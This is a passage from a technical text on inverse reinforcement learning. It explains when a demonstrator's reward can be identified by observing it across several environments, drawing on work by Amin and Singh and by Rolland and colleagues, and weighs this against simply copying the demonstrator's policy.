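A third observation at γ = 0.4 would halve this interval, whichever action the demonstrator chose. Further observations keep shrinking the interval, but they reduce it to a point only if the learner knows that the demonstrator is exactly indifferent.

Some sets of environments can't distinguish between very different values of v. For example, varying q at γ = 0.5 moves the boundary only between 0 and u/2. If v is negative, the demonstrator tries to leave state 2 for every positive q, so the learner can't tell whether v is −5 or −1,000. To find out, the learner would need an environment in which the demonstrator has to weigh a risk of ending up in state 2 against a reward it could gain.

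Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how a learner can design such environments. They assume an exactly optimal demonstrator and a reward that depends only on the state. The reward's scale and an added constant remain unknown, as before, and a constant reward still fits the demonstrations. The learner can identify everything else if it may choose any transition probabilities.

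The method first finds the best and worst states. To do this, it pairs up the states and lets the demonstrator either stay or switch to the other state in the pair. Each environment tests all the pairs at once, which halves the number of candidates. In each state other than these two, the demonstrator then chooses between staying there forever and taking a gamble that leads permanently to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. If the demonstrator takes the gamble, the current state is worth at most the gamble's average reward. A binary search over α measures all the states in parallel.

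The number of environments grows as log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the accuracy after rescaling the rewards to run from 0 to 1. For 100 states and an accuracy of 0.01, this takes about 21 environments, with seven each for the best state, the worst state and the gambles.

Few experimenters have that much control. When only some environments are available, Amin and Singh propose choosing next the one whose least informative outcome removes the most volume from the set of remaining rewards. This greedy rule needs at most n ln(V/ε) environments to come within ε of the volume that the best strategy is guaranteed to remove with n environments, where V is an upper bound on the initial volume.

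They test the approach on 10 × 10 mazes in which the learner can only place walls. One cell has a reward of 10, five cells have a reward of 1 and the rest have a reward of 0. They first try 100 random mazes one at a time, with several settings of Ng and Russell's selection rule. Even for the best combination, the largest error in any cell's estimated reward averages more than 5, half of the largest reward. Behavior in a single maze can show that the demonstrator likes one cell best without showing how the others compare with it.

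### Several environments with an entropy-regularised demonstrator

An entropy-regularised demonstrator provides equations instead of inequalities, so two environments can be enough. If the same reward produces policies π₁ and π₂ in environments 1 and 2, then

β log π₁ + F¹_V₁ = β log π₂ + F²_V₂

where F¹ and F² are the shaping vectors of the two environments and V₁ and V₂ are the unknown value functions. These are |S||A| linear equations in 2|S| unknowns. A constant added to the reward shifts both value functions, so one dimension always remains free. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the learner can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if the coefficient matrix has rank 2|S| − 1. Cao and colleagues had an equivalent condition that was harder to check.

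The only shaping vectors the two environments have in common must be constant, as in the proof of the transfer theorem. The same polynomial argument implies that two randomly drawn sets of transition probabilities satisfy this condition with probability 1. In 100 random trials with 18 states and 5 actions, Rolland and colleagues found the required rank of 35 every time. On a grid of 100 cells, they recovered the reward from two experts whose movements had different amounts of noise, and also from two who differed only in their discount factors.

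Changing only the discount factor is enough to determine the reward up to a constant when every non-constant function of the next state has an expected value that depends on the action in at least one state. The two-state example meets this condition, so entropy-regularised behaviour at γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.3 would be enough if β is known. The exactly optimal demonstrator's choices at the same discount factors gave only an interval of possible rewards.

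Real environments often have more structure than random ones. For example, they may include an exogenous variable, such as the weather, whose evolution depends only on its own past. Any reward that depends only on the weather adds the same amount to every policy's return, so Rolland and colleagues conclude that no number of experts can identify the reward up to a constant. This ambiguity is harmless as long as the weather remains exogenous. The transfer theorem still requires the learner to resolve it, because actions slightly affect the weather in some nearby environments.

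A weaker goal is to learn a reward that transfers to one new environment. Rolland and colleagues prove that two experts are enough for this exactly when a third expert, acting in the new environment, would reveal nothing more about the reward. Equivalently, every vector that is shaping in both observed environments must also be shaping in the new one.

One test uses a grid with 400 states and an exogenous wind. Four experts with different wind distributions were not enough to identify the reward, but the learned reward still produced the optimal policy under a new wind distribution. Another test, also with 400 states, models a firm's investment decisions under exogenous productivity shocks. Two experts gave a rank of 552, short of the 799 needed to identify the reward, yet the learned reward transferred to a third environment with much larger shocks. With the reward restricted to three accounting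 features (output, remaining capital and investment), the same two experts were enough to identify it exactly.

The rank condition assumes exact policies and transition probabilities, so two environments that barely differ can satisfy it but be of little use when these are estimated. In the two-state example, suppose one expert faces q = 1 and the other a slightly lower q. To find the difference between the two states' values, the learner divides a combination of estimated log probabilities by γ(1−q), which multiplies errors in that combination by 4 at q = 1/2 and by 200 at q = 0.99. Rolland and colleagues give a safer test for estimated transitions, which requires the matrix's second-smallest singular value to exceed a multiple of the estimation error. With four actions and γ = 0.9, the multiple is about 2.5.

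### When copying is enough

If the learner will act only in the demonstrated environment, it doesn't need to identify the reward, because copying the policy is enough. Planning with a learned reward also works there. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, with a strictly convex regulariser, optimising any reward that fits the demonstrations reproduces the demonstrator's occupancy measure in that environment.

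Copying the demonstrator can even be the safer choice after the environment changes. Suppose the learner has seen an exactly optimal demonstrator follow "stay in 1, go from 2" at q = 1, and q then falls to 1/2. With u = 1, the true v is at most 1/2, so continuing to leave state 2 loses at most 1/12 in scaled return. The loss has no such limit if the learner plans with an arbitrary reward from the cone. For example, a learner who picks v = 0.4 will stay in state 2, however negative the true v is.

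But copying can't predict how the demonstrator would respond to a change. Rolland and colleagues give the example of a Tobin tax, a tax on financial transactions. To predict its effect, an economist has to know what investors want from trading, because their behaviour without the tax doesn't show how they would adapt to it.

Copying also fails when the effects of actions change. Suppose the demonstrator cares only about being in state 1, and in a new environment "stay" switches states while "go" keeps the current one. A learner who copies "stay in 1, go from 2" gets stuck in state 2 and spends only a quarter of its discounted time in state 1. A learner who knows that the reward depends only on the state, and isn't constant, can infer from the original demonstrations that state 1 has the higher reward. With two states, this determines the reward up to a positive scale factor and an additive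 constant, so planning with it is optimal in any environment. In the new environment, the resulting policy spends three quarters of its discounted time in state 1.
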